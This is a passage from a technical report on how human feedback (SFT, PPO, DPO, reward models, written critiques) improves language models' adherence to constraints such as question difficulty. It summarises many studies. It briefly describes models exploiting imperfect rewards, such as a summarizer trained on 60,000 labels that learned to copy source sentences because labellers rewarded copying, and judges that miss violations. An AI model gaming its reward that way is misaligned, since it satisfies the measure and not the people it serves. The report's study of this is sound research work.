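3. The software subtracts the penalty. If the current model is 148 times as likely as the starting model to write this question, the logarithm of the ratio is 5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.5. That leaves 1.0.
4. A further network, the value function, has estimated what the model would normally earn on this request. If the estimate was 0.4, the question did 0.6 better than expected.
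5. The software makes the question's tokens more probable in proportion to that 0.6. (A result below the estimate would make them less probable.) PPO limits each step by ignoring any gain from moving a token's probability too far from its value in step 1.

Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 requests that had no human labels. People influenced it only through the reward model and the starting model.

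The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those people judged. It also has a neat interpretation. Korbak shows that reinforcement learning with this kind of penalty amounts to Bayesian inference, in which the starting model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence. Without the pretraining term, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_\phi(x, y)}{\beta}\right),$$

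where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes a hard question for 10% of the requests that ask for one, and the reward model scores every hard question 1 point above every easy one. With $\beta = 0.5$, training would ideally multiply the odds of a hard question by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises the share to 45%. With $\beta = 0.25$ it reaches 86%. With no penalty at all, the ideal model would write only the highest-scoring question it could find, every time.

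The formula also shows why SFT usually comes first. If the starting model wrote hard questions only 0.1% of the time, the same reward and $\beta = 0.25$ would raise the share to just 5%. In practice the share would be lower, because PPO learns only from outputs the model writes, and those would almost never include a hard question to reinforce.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO gets a similar result from preference pairs without fitting a reward model or sampling new outputs during training. It uses the formula for $\pi^*$ in reverse. If a model is the best possible one for some reward, then that reward must be

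$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed starting model, usually the one SFT produced. The term with $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w - \ell_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \ell_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)},$$

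where $i$ is $w$ for the chosen output and $l$ for the rejected one. Each logarithm $\ell_i$ is positive if training has made that output more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.

Take the teacher's "Why" question as the chosen output and an easy question as the rejected one. Before training, the model and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are 0, the implied probability that the teacher prefers the chosen question is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Some way into training, suppose the logarithms are +2 and −1. The model has become 7.4 times as likely to write the chosen question and about a third as likely to write the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$:

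$$\text{margin} = 0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3, \qquad \sigma(0.3) = 0.57, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log 0.57 = 0.55.$$

The next update moves the weights in the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen question and lowers that of the rejected one. The gradient is scaled by $\beta$ times the probability the model gives to the wrong order, here $0.1 \times 0.43 = 0.043$. This factor was 0.05 at the start and would be 0.005 if the model gave the correct order a probability of 0.95. Pairs that the model already orders correctly with high confidence therefore have little further effect.

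The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. Values of −1 and −4 give the same margin of 0.3 and the same loss, but they mean the model has become less likely to write either question. The lost probability has gone to other outputs, which may be worse than both. PPO would sample and score some of those outputs, whereas DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. One remedy is to sample from the updated model, collect new judgements, and train again. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) cites two 2025 projects that use such an iterative strategy to keep improving instruction following. It also lists other methods that skip the reward model. One of these, KTO, takes single outputs labelled good or bad, which would suit the publisher's pass-or-fail marks.

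### What makes a pair teach the constraint

The corrected eel question is harder than the original, but it is also longer and in a different format, and the preference label applies to all of those differences at once. DPO could lower the loss on this pair by making the model add options without making its questions harder.

To teach difficulty, a comparison should use two outputs that differ in little else. The publisher could pair "Why do eels store fat before they leave the river?" with "What do eels stop doing before they leave the river?", which a single sentence of the passage answers. Both questions have ten words and the same ending, and the publisher can give each four answer options. To get such pairs, the publisher could ask the model for two questions about the same passage, requesting a "hard" one and then an "easy" one, and have a teacher confirm that they differ in difficulty.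 The chosen questions shouldn't all begin with "Why" and the rejected ones with "What", or the model may learn to produce the opening word rather than the difficulty.

Each pair can also be reused with the opposite request. If the request is for an easy question instead of a hard one, the preference between the two outputs reverses. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) presents a dataset of 10,167 paired training samples, built largely by prompting a language model, in which the preference between two outputs reverses when the stated criterion changes. Reversed pairs stop a reward model from ignoring the request. A model that gives each question the same score whether the request is for an easy or a hard one must get one of the two labels wrong, and its average loss can't go below 0.69, the same as guessing.

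*A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested how large the difference in adherence between the chosen and rejected outputs should be, using constraints that a program can check. The researchers generated 48,000 requests with four to six constraints each, drawn from a list of 23. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 outputs for each request, and a program counted how many constraints each output met. No person judged the outputs. The researchers then paired outputs so that the chosen and the rejected one each met a set number of constraints, and trained the same model on these pairs with DPO. The test constraints differed from those in the training data and included the ones in IFEval, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues.

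High-contrast pairs, in which the chosen output meets many more constraints than the rejected one, worked better than low-contrast pairs. For requests with four constraints, the researchers used chosen outputs that met three and varied how many the rejected output met. The IFEval score was 79.0 when the rejected output met none, 78.7 when it met one, and 74.6 when it met two. The model scored 71.7 before training on these pairs. The size of the gap mattered more than the quality of the chosen output. Pairs in which the chosen output met three constraints and the rejected one met none scored 79.0, about the same as the 79.2 for pairs that met four and one. The chosen output therefore doesn't have to meet every constraint, which helps a publisher whose model rarely writes a question that does.

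Mixing high- and low-contrast pairs raised the IFEval score from 78.5 to 80.0 with four-constraint requests but lowered it from 78.9 to 78.5 with five-constraint requests.

This is consistent with the advice to keep pairs similar, because contrast in this experiment means a difference in adherence, and the advice concerns all other differences. Two independently written outputs differ in wording, content and length. If they also differ by three constraints, adherence accounts for much of the difference between them, but if they differ by one, it may account for little. A second comparison supports this reading. Kim and colleagues also built pairs with a tree search that branches partway through an output, so that both versions share an opening. Shared openings improved IFEval results by 0.4 to 2.9 points in the four comparisons where outputs differed by one constraint, and changed them by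 between −0.7 and +0.3 points in the four where outputs differed by three. Keeping the rest of the text constant seems to matter most when the difference in adherence is small.

Difficulty is a single constraint, so pairs that isolate it are low-contrast by this measure. The publisher can increase the contrast by pairing clearly hard questions with clearly easy ones and leaving out medium ones. That would also reduce labelling errors, since teachers are most likely to disagree about close pairs. The program that labelled pairs in the experiment made no such errors, so high contrast may help more with human labels. Models also learn slowly from close pairs. *What Do LLMs Learn First?* (Li, Wang and Zhao) reports that during DPO, models learn to handle complex prompts early and to tell similar outputs apart more gradually.

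Models trained on requests with six constraints generally did worse than those trained on requests with four. With independently written outputs, this held even in tests with six constraints, where 12.3% of outputs from the six-constraint models met all of them, against 14.3% from the four-constraint models. With shared openings and the same large contrast, the two performed equally well.

Kim and colleagues also ran SFT on the chosen outputs alone. This raised the IFEval score from 71.7 to 74.8, while DPO on the full pairs reached 78.7. In the hardest test, with six constraints, SFT left the share of fully compliant outputs at about 7%, while DPO raised it to about 14%. The rejected outputs evidently carry a lot of information. However, the chosen outputs were the model's own, so the experiment did not test SFT on human corrections, which might do better.

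### A separate reward for each attribute

A single reward model that learned from overall preferences contains whatever trade-offs the raters made between writing and difficulty. The publisher can avoid this by fitting one reward model per attribute and adding up the scores:

$$R(x, y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x, y),$$

where $r_k$ is the score for attribute $k$ and $w_k$ is a weight the publisher chooses. In the earlier example, a fluent easy question beat a clumsy hard one by 4 points to 3, because the right level earned only 1 point. With separate scores, the publisher can multiply the score for level by 3, and the hard question wins by 5 to 4. It can also change the weights later without collecting new judgements.

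Fine-grained RLHF, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, also records where in the text a fault occurs. Annotators marked faulty stretches of long answers by type of fault, and separate reward models trained on these labels scored relevance for parts of sentences, factual accuracy for whole sentences, and completeness for the full answer. PPO can then lower the probability of the faulty sentence instead of spreading the penalty over every token. For a multiple-choice question, one reward model could score the difficulty of the stem and another the plausibility of each wrong option.

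When scores are added, excellent writing can make up for the wrong difficulty. Rewarding only outputs that meet every constraint would match what the teacher needs, but a model that almost never meets them all would then receive almost no signal. A weighted sum with a large weight on adherence is a reasonable compromise early in training.

Separate scores still don't explain why an answer got a low mark. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed categories may be too coarse, since a low mark for factual correctness doesn't show where the mistake is in an answer of several thousand words. They instead have people write down what is wrong.

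### Training on written critiques

A written critique such as "Too easy, because the first sentence gives the answer" is more informative than a rating of 2 out of 7, but none of the objectives described so far can use it. The usual solution is to have a language model revise the output in response to the critique, and then to train on the revision.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) first tested whether models could revise text as instructed. A program generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words, along with instructions to remove up to three specific ones. A revision counted as correct only if it exactly matched the target sentence. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5% of the time. The next largest, with about 6.7 billion, succeeded 8.7% of the time, and the two smallest about 1%. The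 versions of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues had trained to follow instructions did no better overall, and the largest of them scored 35.6%. Only the largest models could use the feedback meaningfully, and even they failed more than half the time on an edit that is trivial for a person.

The researchers then used the largest models to learn summarization from critiques that people wrote:

1. A model wrote summaries of 100 Reddit posts, and a person wrote a critique of each.
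2. The model wrote 20 revisions of each summary, with the post and the critique in view.
3. Software picked the revision whose meaning was closest to the critique's, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts.
4. SFT trained GPT-3 on the chosen revisions, with only the post as input.

In step 4 the model learns to write the improved version directly, without a critique. In a test on 100 new posts, evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the uncorrected first summaries. In a direct comparison between the two models, the critique-trained one won 57% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the results are encouraging for 100 critiques but don't establish much of an advantage. The evidence that the critiques affected the revisions is stronger. Of the selected revisions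 written with a critique in view, 72% took up at least one of its points, compared with 15% of the revisions written without it.

Step 3 wouldn't work well for the eel question. Critiques of summaries often describe what the summary should contain, so it makes sense to pick the revision most similar to the critique. But a hard question about eels isn't particularly similar to the words "too easy", so the publisher would need a teacher to pick the best revision.

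Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected human critiques on a much larger scale. More than 7,000 paid annotators took part, and they were not allowed to use language models. Three to five of them critiqued each response, and the researchers kept the critiques from the three who agreed most about how helpful it was. Other annotators then edited the responses in line with the critiques. The data covers about 82,000 responses with critiques and 14,500 with edits. Some early editors ignored the critiques and changed what they themselves disliked, so the researchers had that work redone and kept the bad edits as rejected examples.

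The researchers trained one model to write critiques and another to apply them. After SFT alone, the editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the critique identified clear problems. The researchers suspect that the token-by-token loss caused this. A human edit keeps most of the original words, so the model can predict most tokens correctly by copying the original. They fitted a reward model to pairs in which the rejected version was either a bad edit or no edit, and reinforcement learning against it removed the copying. A publisher that trains a model to revise questions is likely to see the same problem, because making an easy question hard may require changing only a few words.

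When this system is in use, its critiques come from the trained model, not from people. The system raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests with an AI judge, from 85.0 to 87.0. An editor trained without critiques lowered the score slightly, to 84.5. These differences are close to the margin of error, which is about 1.5 points. Sampling many responses, critiques and edits and keeping the best gave a clearer gain, to 92.7. In a small check, people judged the scaled-up system's response better in 16 of 44 cases and worse in 7.

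Only the last experiment changed the weights of the model that writes the first draft. SFT on about 22,000 of the system's final responses raised Llama 3.3 70B's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 88.8 without any critique or editing step. The benchmark measures general helpfulness, so the effect on adherence to particular constraints is unknown.

By 2026, researchers were building critiques into reinforcement learning, although people no longer wrote them. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common replacement for PPO. GRPO drops the value function and compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs written for the same request. If one of eight questions passes and earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.125, so the passing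 question gets a push of +0.875 and the others get −0.125 each. If all eight fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the request. This would often happen to a model that leans towards easy questions when it is asked for hard ones.

The GOLF method puts the failed attempts and a critique of each into one prompt and asks the model to write improved versions. If every attempt in the group failed and an improved version passes, that version replaces one of the failures. The model then trains on it as a response to the original request, without the critiques. The model also trains on the revision task, so its revisions improve during training. For open-ended requests, a large language model judge wrote the critiques. For verifiable constraints, the researchers turned the output of the checking code into sentences.

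On IFEval, GOLF raised Qwen-3-8B from 83.6 to 87.8, compared with 84.8 for GRPO alone. On IFBench, another set of program-checked constraints, GOLF raised it from 27.0 to 38.3. GRPO alone reached 35.7, so most of that gain didn't depend on critiques. Removing the critiques lowered the average instruction-following result by 3.6%, and removing the other failed attempts lowered it by 2.0%. On open-ended tasks the losses were much larger, at 18.9% and 12.2%. Critiques seem to add more when a program can't check the result, as is the case with difficulty for the publisher. Model size is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022, since Huang and colleagues got these gains from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters revising their own work.

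### Choosing a route

With only a hundred or so judgements, the publisher should probably have skilled teachers write corrections or critiques and use SFT. A reward model would have too little data to learn from, and a hundred pass-or-fail marks might cover only ten hard questions. SFT also costs the least to run. If the publisher later moves on to PPO or DPO, the SFT work will still be useful, because both methods work best from a model that already succeeds some of the time.

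When thousands of quick labels are available, control tokens are a good option for a graded constraint such as difficulty, because an output at any level is a usable example. They are less suitable for a constraint such as "exactly one correct answer", because nobody will request outputs that fail it. Training on pairs or pass-or-fail labels makes better use of those failed outputs.

DPO is a good default once the publisher has a few thousand pairs that isolate the constraint. It needs only the model in training and the fixed starting model, whereas PPO also needs a reward model, a value function and a steady supply of new outputs. PPO makes more sense for judged constraints that take many forms, because a reward model trained on the teachers' judgements can score far more outputs than they could read. *LearnLM* reports that reinforcement learning was significantly more effective than SFT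 for following teaching instructions, because preference judgements captured subtle differences in how the model interpreted them over long conversations. But better examples can make up for much of what a simpler objective lacks. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, SFT on revisions guided by critiques took Qwen-3-8B to 34.3 on IFBench, compared with 35.7 for GRPO.

The publisher doesn't need human judgements for length and lettered options, since a program can label any number of pairs or supply the reward directly. Teachers' time is better spent on difficulty and question type. Written critiques cost the most per output, so the publisher should save them for requests where the model fails every time and there is no good output to score highly or prefer in a comparison.

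## How much human feedback improves instruction following

Few experiments directly measure how much human feedback improves a model's adherence to constraints. Most use human judgement both to train the model and to evaluate it, by asking people which of two models' outputs they prefer. They measure adherence to explicit constraints only as a secondary outcome, if at all.

### InstructGPT

In the best-known test, published in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on contractors' example outputs and rankings to produce models called InstructGPT. They tested these models on requests from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest, 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the same model without the fine-tuning 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points).

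GPT-3 does much better when its prompt starts with a few worked examples, so comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 without them overstates the benefit of fine-tuning. When GPT-3 had such a prompt, raters preferred InstructGPT's output 71% of the time (plus or minus 4 points). The test requests may also have favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models, but the results were similar on requests customers had written for GPT-3.

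Labellers also marked whether each output satisfied a constraint in the request, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." The InstructGPT models did this more often than GPT-3, but the size of the improvement is unclear. The paper reports the results only as bars on charts, without exact values for GPT-3, the SFT models or the RLHF models. The main chart averages over three model sizes, and its scale is marked only up to 50%. The rates are also hard to interpret because some requests may have contained no constraint to satisfy.

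Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that InstructGPT performed worse when a request contained several explicit constraints, or one that is difficult for language models, such as writing a set number of sentences. The teacher's request for a hard four-option question in at most 60 words is an example.

The preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 doesn't seem to depend on the tastes of the people who labelled the training data. Labellers who had produced none of that data and had not taken the screening test preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers. They agreed with each other on 77.3% of comparisons, compared with 72.6% for the original group. But neither group knew the situation behind a request, so they could count paragraphs but couldn't tell whether a question was hard for a particular class.

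### Demonstrations and comparisons

Labellers preferred the finished InstructGPT model 73.4% of the time over the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which was trained only on the contractors' 13,000 or so example outputs (demonstrations). So training on comparisons added something that the demonstrations hadn't. The demonstrations mattered too, especially their relevance. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred those models to the SFT model only 29.8% and 26.8% of the time, respectively.

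The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of each stage's share. InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 corresponds to a lead of 1.7 points, and its 73.4% win rate over the SFT model to a lead of 1.0. By this estimate, a little under 60% of the total gain came from the comparisons and the rest from the demonstrations. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact split, because the same method predicts that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, and the measured figure was 78%. The SFT model also owed something to the comparisons, because the researchers had used the reward model to choose which version to keep. The split is also for gains in preference, and gains in adherence might divide quite differently.

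### Teachers' preferences in a university course

*Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, 2025) describes a much smaller project that is closer to the publisher's situation. The model commented on students' work in a probability course. For each answer, a teaching assistant saw two AI-written comments and could choose one, edit one or write a new one. After each assignment, the researchers used these choices to fine-tune the model, Llama 3.1 8B, with DPO. The average dataset had 1,408 preference examples.

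Ten current or former members of the course staff then compared comments without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the DPO model's comments 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% (p = 0.007), and rejected both in the remaining 3%. They rated the DPO model's comments 3.13 out of 5 for insight, compared with 2.79 for GPT-4o's and 2.82 for those of an SFT model trained on comments from earlier terms. So training on a modest number of local preferences let a small model beat a much stronger general model of the time, which imitation alone hadn't achieved.

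The DPO data contained many corrections, so this doesn't show that choosing between outputs is better than correcting them. Whenever an assistant edited or wrote a comment, it became the preferred output in two pairs, one with each AI suggestion. On the third assignment, assistants wrote 68.9% of the comments themselves, so a person's own text was the preferred output in roughly four in five of the resulting pairs.

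The study also didn't test explicit constraints. Evaluators chose whichever comment better suited their own teaching. The DPO model, which they preferred, scored lower than GPT-4o on at least one property that a teacher might require. With GPT-4o as an automatic judge, the DPO model's comments scored 0.16 out of 1 for suggesting improvements, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o's comments and 0.32 for those the teaching staff wrote. If the request had said "include a suggestion", the DPO model might have followed it less well than GPT-4o.

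### How many judgements training needs

For a simple change of style, a few thousand human judgements can be enough. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a happier or more descriptive way. People chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. People preferred the model trained on 5,000 choices to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Models trained on 10,000 and 20,000 choices had similar results. In direct comparisons, the models trained on 20,000 choices beat those trained on 5,000 only 52% and 53% of the time.

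A graded constraint such as question difficulty probably needs more human feedback than the happiness task did. In the happiness task, the reward model could learn a single rule, since a happier continuation was always better. For difficulty, the better question depends on the level requested, and a question meant to be medium can be too easy or too hard. Happiness also shows in the wording of a single sentence, while difficulty depends on the passage, the answer options and the pupils.

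Another of the paper's experiments suggests that reproducing a scale takes several times as many labels as pushing a model in one direction. The researchers replaced the human labellers with an automatic classifier of product reviews. They needed 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's choices to train a model nearly as well as they could by using its scores directly, though this was with a smaller model and a stricter test.

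More labels don't reliably help if people are judging the wrong thing. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues collected up to 60,000 labels. The model trained on all of them beat the one trained on 15,000 in 79% of comparisons on Reddit posts, but only 47% on news articles. The 60,000-label model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. The researchers suspect that labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. On the Reddit task, labellers made the same four-way choice as the researchers only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% agreement among the researchers themselves and 25% expected from guessing.

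The most relevant recent figures are from Meta. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, had experts mark whether outputs met each criterion in a rubric, and trained a verifier, a reward model that checks the criteria one at a time, to reproduce these verdicts. They used about 5,000 prompts for SFT and 14,000 for reinforcement learning. The verifier's agreement with experts on new examples rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after SFT and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning. (These are F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false positives, and 1 is perfect.)

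After training with this verifier as the source of reward, Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion on 58.1% of requests, up from 51.4%, according to an AI judge. This is more direct evidence about adherence than a preference win rate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the experts' verdicts. The gain also depended on how the researchers turned verdicts into a reward. The model reached 58.1% when they rewarded only outputs that met every criterion, but 53.6% when they gave partial credit. Its IFEval score barely moved, from 89.9 to 90.0, but it had little room to rise. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) also found that most models overfit to the constraints in such benchmarks.

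In a small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 80% of a set of 402 AdvancedIF prompts. Experts wrote the scoring criteria, but an AI judge applied them. The model's average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, and then fell.

The publisher can't use general preference data to make up for a shortage of feedback on adherence, because such data rarely records whether an output met a constraint. For example, MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, has four human judgements for each of 10,461 comparisons. It records separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but none for adherence.

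### Human labels and AI labels

In 2019, human labels clearly beat a ready-made automatic scorer. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their happiness model with one trained on the product-review classifier's scores, people preferred the human-trained model 77% of the time. Current AI judges are much harder to beat. On the experts' rubric verdicts, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 with no further training, about the same as the 0.728 scored by the verifier that He and colleagues trained. The experts' labels had brought a weaker judge up to the level of a stronger one that was already available. Training a judge can still make sense because strong AI judges cost more to run. But Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, report that strong judges also generalize better to unfamiliar inputs than reward models trained on human preferences.

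In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) replaced human labels of constraint adherence with automatic ones. For each constraint that requires judgment, such as tone or audience, a model wrote one output with the constraint in the request and one without it. The researchers labelled the first as meeting the constraint and the second as failing it, without anyone checking. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels for the same data, about 14,000 examples in all. On a test set of only about 1,400 examples, the model trained on human labels was right 86.1% of the time and the other 85.3%, so the difference could easily be chance.

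This worked because the automatic labels were mostly correct. In a check on 50 requests, they ranked outputs almost exactly as three human annotators did. The method assumes that a model usually meets a constraint when asked, and that assumption fails for the publisher. If the model writes easy questions when the teacher asks for hard ones, the automatic labels would mark those easy questions as hard. Human labels are most useful for constraints the model can't yet meet.

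The form of the label seems to matter more than its source. Ren and colleagues trained one reward model on pass-or-fail labels for each constraint and another on comparisons, then used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter model. Pass-or-fail labels raised its score from 61.7 to 71.7 on IFEval and from 41.7 to 49.1 on FollowBench. Comparisons raised its IFEval score to only 65.6 and lowered its FollowBench score to 39.4. People supplied neither set of labels, but the result supports asking human annotators to judge each constraint separately.

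How much an AI judge can be trusted depends on the constraint and on how often outputs fail. *RECAST* reports that experts and a model agreed 90.1% of the time on whether outputs had broken a constraint. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), programs agreed perfectly with people on length and other countable constraints. For constraints on meaning, chance-corrected agreement between AI judges and people rose from 0.72 to 0.85 when the researchers improved the judging set-up.

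An AI judge can agree with people on most checks and still miss most violations. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) compared human and AI verdicts on 486 constraint checks from conversations in which models developed ideas over several turns. People found 61 violations, and the AI judge missed 48 of them. It also reported 13 violations where people found none. The two therefore agreed on 87% of the checks, but Cohen's kappa is only about 0.24. A model trained on this judge's verdicts would be rewarded for most of its violations.

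The publisher could divide the labelling between people and a language model instead of choosing one source. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends each comparison to one or the other, and reports better labels as a result. For adherence, people should spend some of their time checking outputs that the AI judge has passed, because most of the missed failures are there.

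### What a win rate says about adherence

Suppose the publisher's new model beats its old one in 71% of comparisons, the same rate at which InstructGPT beat GPT-3 with worked examples. Assume that whenever only one of two questions meets the constraint, teachers choose that one. If the two models are otherwise equally good and their failures are independent, then

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}}{2},$$

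where $a$ is the share of a model's questions that meet the constraint. A win rate of 71% would mean that adherence had risen by 42 percentage points, for example from 30% to 72%.

But the new model could reach the same win rate without meeting the constraint more often. If both models meet it 40% of the time, exactly one question complies in 48% of pairs. If teachers always choose the complying question, each model wins half of those pairs. The new model still wins 71% overall if its questions are otherwise better and it wins 90% of the remaining pairs. Real teachers won't always put the constraint first, so adherence could even have fallen.

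A large improvement can also have little effect on a win rate. If one request in ten asks for a hard question, and the model goes from never writing one to always writing one, its overall win rate rises only from 50% to 55%.

Collecting a separate mark for each constraint alongside the preference avoids both problems. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, three linguists scored 200 outputs separately for adherence, helpfulness and overall quality. The publisher's teachers have to read both questions anyway, so the extra marks add little work when the constraint is visible on the page.

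## Evidence on difficulty level and task type

Researchers who study difficulty control usually measure adherence by comparing the level they requested with an estimate of the level the model produced. This avoids the ambiguity of win rates. But few of them train on people's judgements of the outputs. The training labels mostly come from question-answering programs, text scorers or other language models. People contribute by labelling texts for another purpose or by checking the final results.

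### Programs in place of pupils

In the experiment closest to the publisher's problem, Tomikawa and Uto trained Llama 3.1 8B to write four-option questions about a passage at a requested difficulty (*Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization*). They started from RACE, a large collection of reading-comprehension questions written by English teachers. RACE has no difficulty levels, and collecting answers from real learners to estimate them would have been very expensive, so they had programs answer the questions as simulated students.

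To get models of varying ability, the researchers trained ten small language models on 4,887 RACE questions. They then made ten versions of each by retraining only the last layer on between 10% and 100% of those questions. They dropped the versions that answered fewer than 30% of questions correctly, since guessing gives 25%. The remaining 77 versions answered 87,866 other questions, and the researchers used the Rasch model to estimate each question's difficulty from the right and wrong answers.

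In the SFT stage, the model received a passage and a difficulty from −3 (easiest) to 3 (hardest), and learned to write the teacher's question that had that difficulty. The DPO stage used the same question as the chosen output and a random other question about the same passage as the rejected output. The chosen question is the better match because the requested difficulty is its own estimated difficulty; nobody compared the two questions.

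These pairs do not follow the advice to vary only the constraint, since two questions about one passage can also differ in topic, wording and length. In some pairs, the two questions are nearly equal in difficulty, which makes the label arbitrary. The method can still work because a question chosen for one request can be rejected for another, as in reversed pairs, so the model gains little from preferring a topic or style regardless of the request.

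For the test, the researchers requested 61 levels, from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1, for each of 300 new passages, and the same 77 programs answered the generated questions. The mean absolute error was 1.41 after SFT and 1.07 after DPO. They also tried GPT-4.1 mini with worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The average difficulty at three of the requested levels was:

| Requested | SFT | SFT, then DPO | GPT-4.1 mini, longest prompt |
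|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.25 | −1.89 | −1.22 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.32 | −1.55 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.18 | −1.21 |

After SFT, the model's difficulty range was too narrow. Raising the requested difficulty by 4 points raised the actual difficulty by only 2.5. DPO widened the range to 4.1 points, which helped at both extremes but made the average worse in the middle. A publisher that mostly needs medium questions might therefore gain little from this DPO stage.

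After DPO, the averages are within about 0.3 of the requested level, but a single question typically misses by around 1. SFT barely improved on a model that always wrote questions of difficulty exactly 0, which would have a mean error of about 1.5 on this test. Suppose the teacher requests a difficulty of 1, which a pupil of ability 0 should have a 27% chance of answering correctly. If the question misses by 1.07, the real chance is either 11% or 52%. That could be good enough for filling a question bank that the publisher will try out on pupils later, but not for giving the teacher one hard question on demand.

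DPO also made the questions more useful for measuring ability. Under the Rasch model, the information a question provides about a person's ability is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is that person's chance of answering correctly. It is highest, at 0.25, when $P$ is 50%. For someone whose ability equals the requested difficulty, the average information per question was 0.163 after SFT and 0.186 after DPO. Information adds up across questions, so a test made of the DPO model's questions could be about 12% shorter than one made of the SFT model's and equally precise, if pupils respond as the programs did.

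GPT-4.1 mini wrote easy questions whatever level the researchers requested. This is a fairly weak test of prompting, though, because the model is small and the prompt defined difficulty only through the numerical scale and the examples. A stronger model might do better with a description of what makes a question hard, such as having to combine information from two paragraphs.

### What simulated difficulty measures

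The same 77 programs set the training labels and scored the results, so the experiment shows that the model learned which questions are hard for those programs. No pupil answered any of the generated questions. The programs are also less varied than their number suggests, because they come from only ten base models. In some ways they are more like ten pupils tested at several stages of a course than 77 different pupils.

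Some of the apparent control at high difficulty levels may come from faulty questions that nobody could answer properly, since the difficulty results include them. The Rasch model gives the median program only a 9% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 2.18, well below the 25% it would get by guessing. A program can do that badly only if it favors a wrong option over the right one. A good wrong option can mislead a weak reader in this way, but a mistake in the answer key has the same effect. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, found exactly one correct option in 76% of the DPO model's questions and 72% of the SFT model's, compared with 91% of the teachers' questions.

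It probably isn't the whole explanation. Tomikawa and Uto also had GPT-4.1 mini classify the reasoning each question required, leaving out those it judged unanswerable. As the requested difficulty rose, fewer questions could be answered by matching words in the passage and more required combining several sentences. The trend was stronger after DPO than after SFT. So the model had learned to write questions that require more reasoning, which should make them harder for people too.

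The publisher could check how well simulated difficulty matches difficulty for pupils by having pupils answer a sample of the generated questions. If the two measures had the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, two sets of questions 4 points apart for the programs would be only about 2 points apart for pupils, on average. The publisher would then have about half as much control over difficulty as the simulation suggested.

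### A reward based on human-labelled texts

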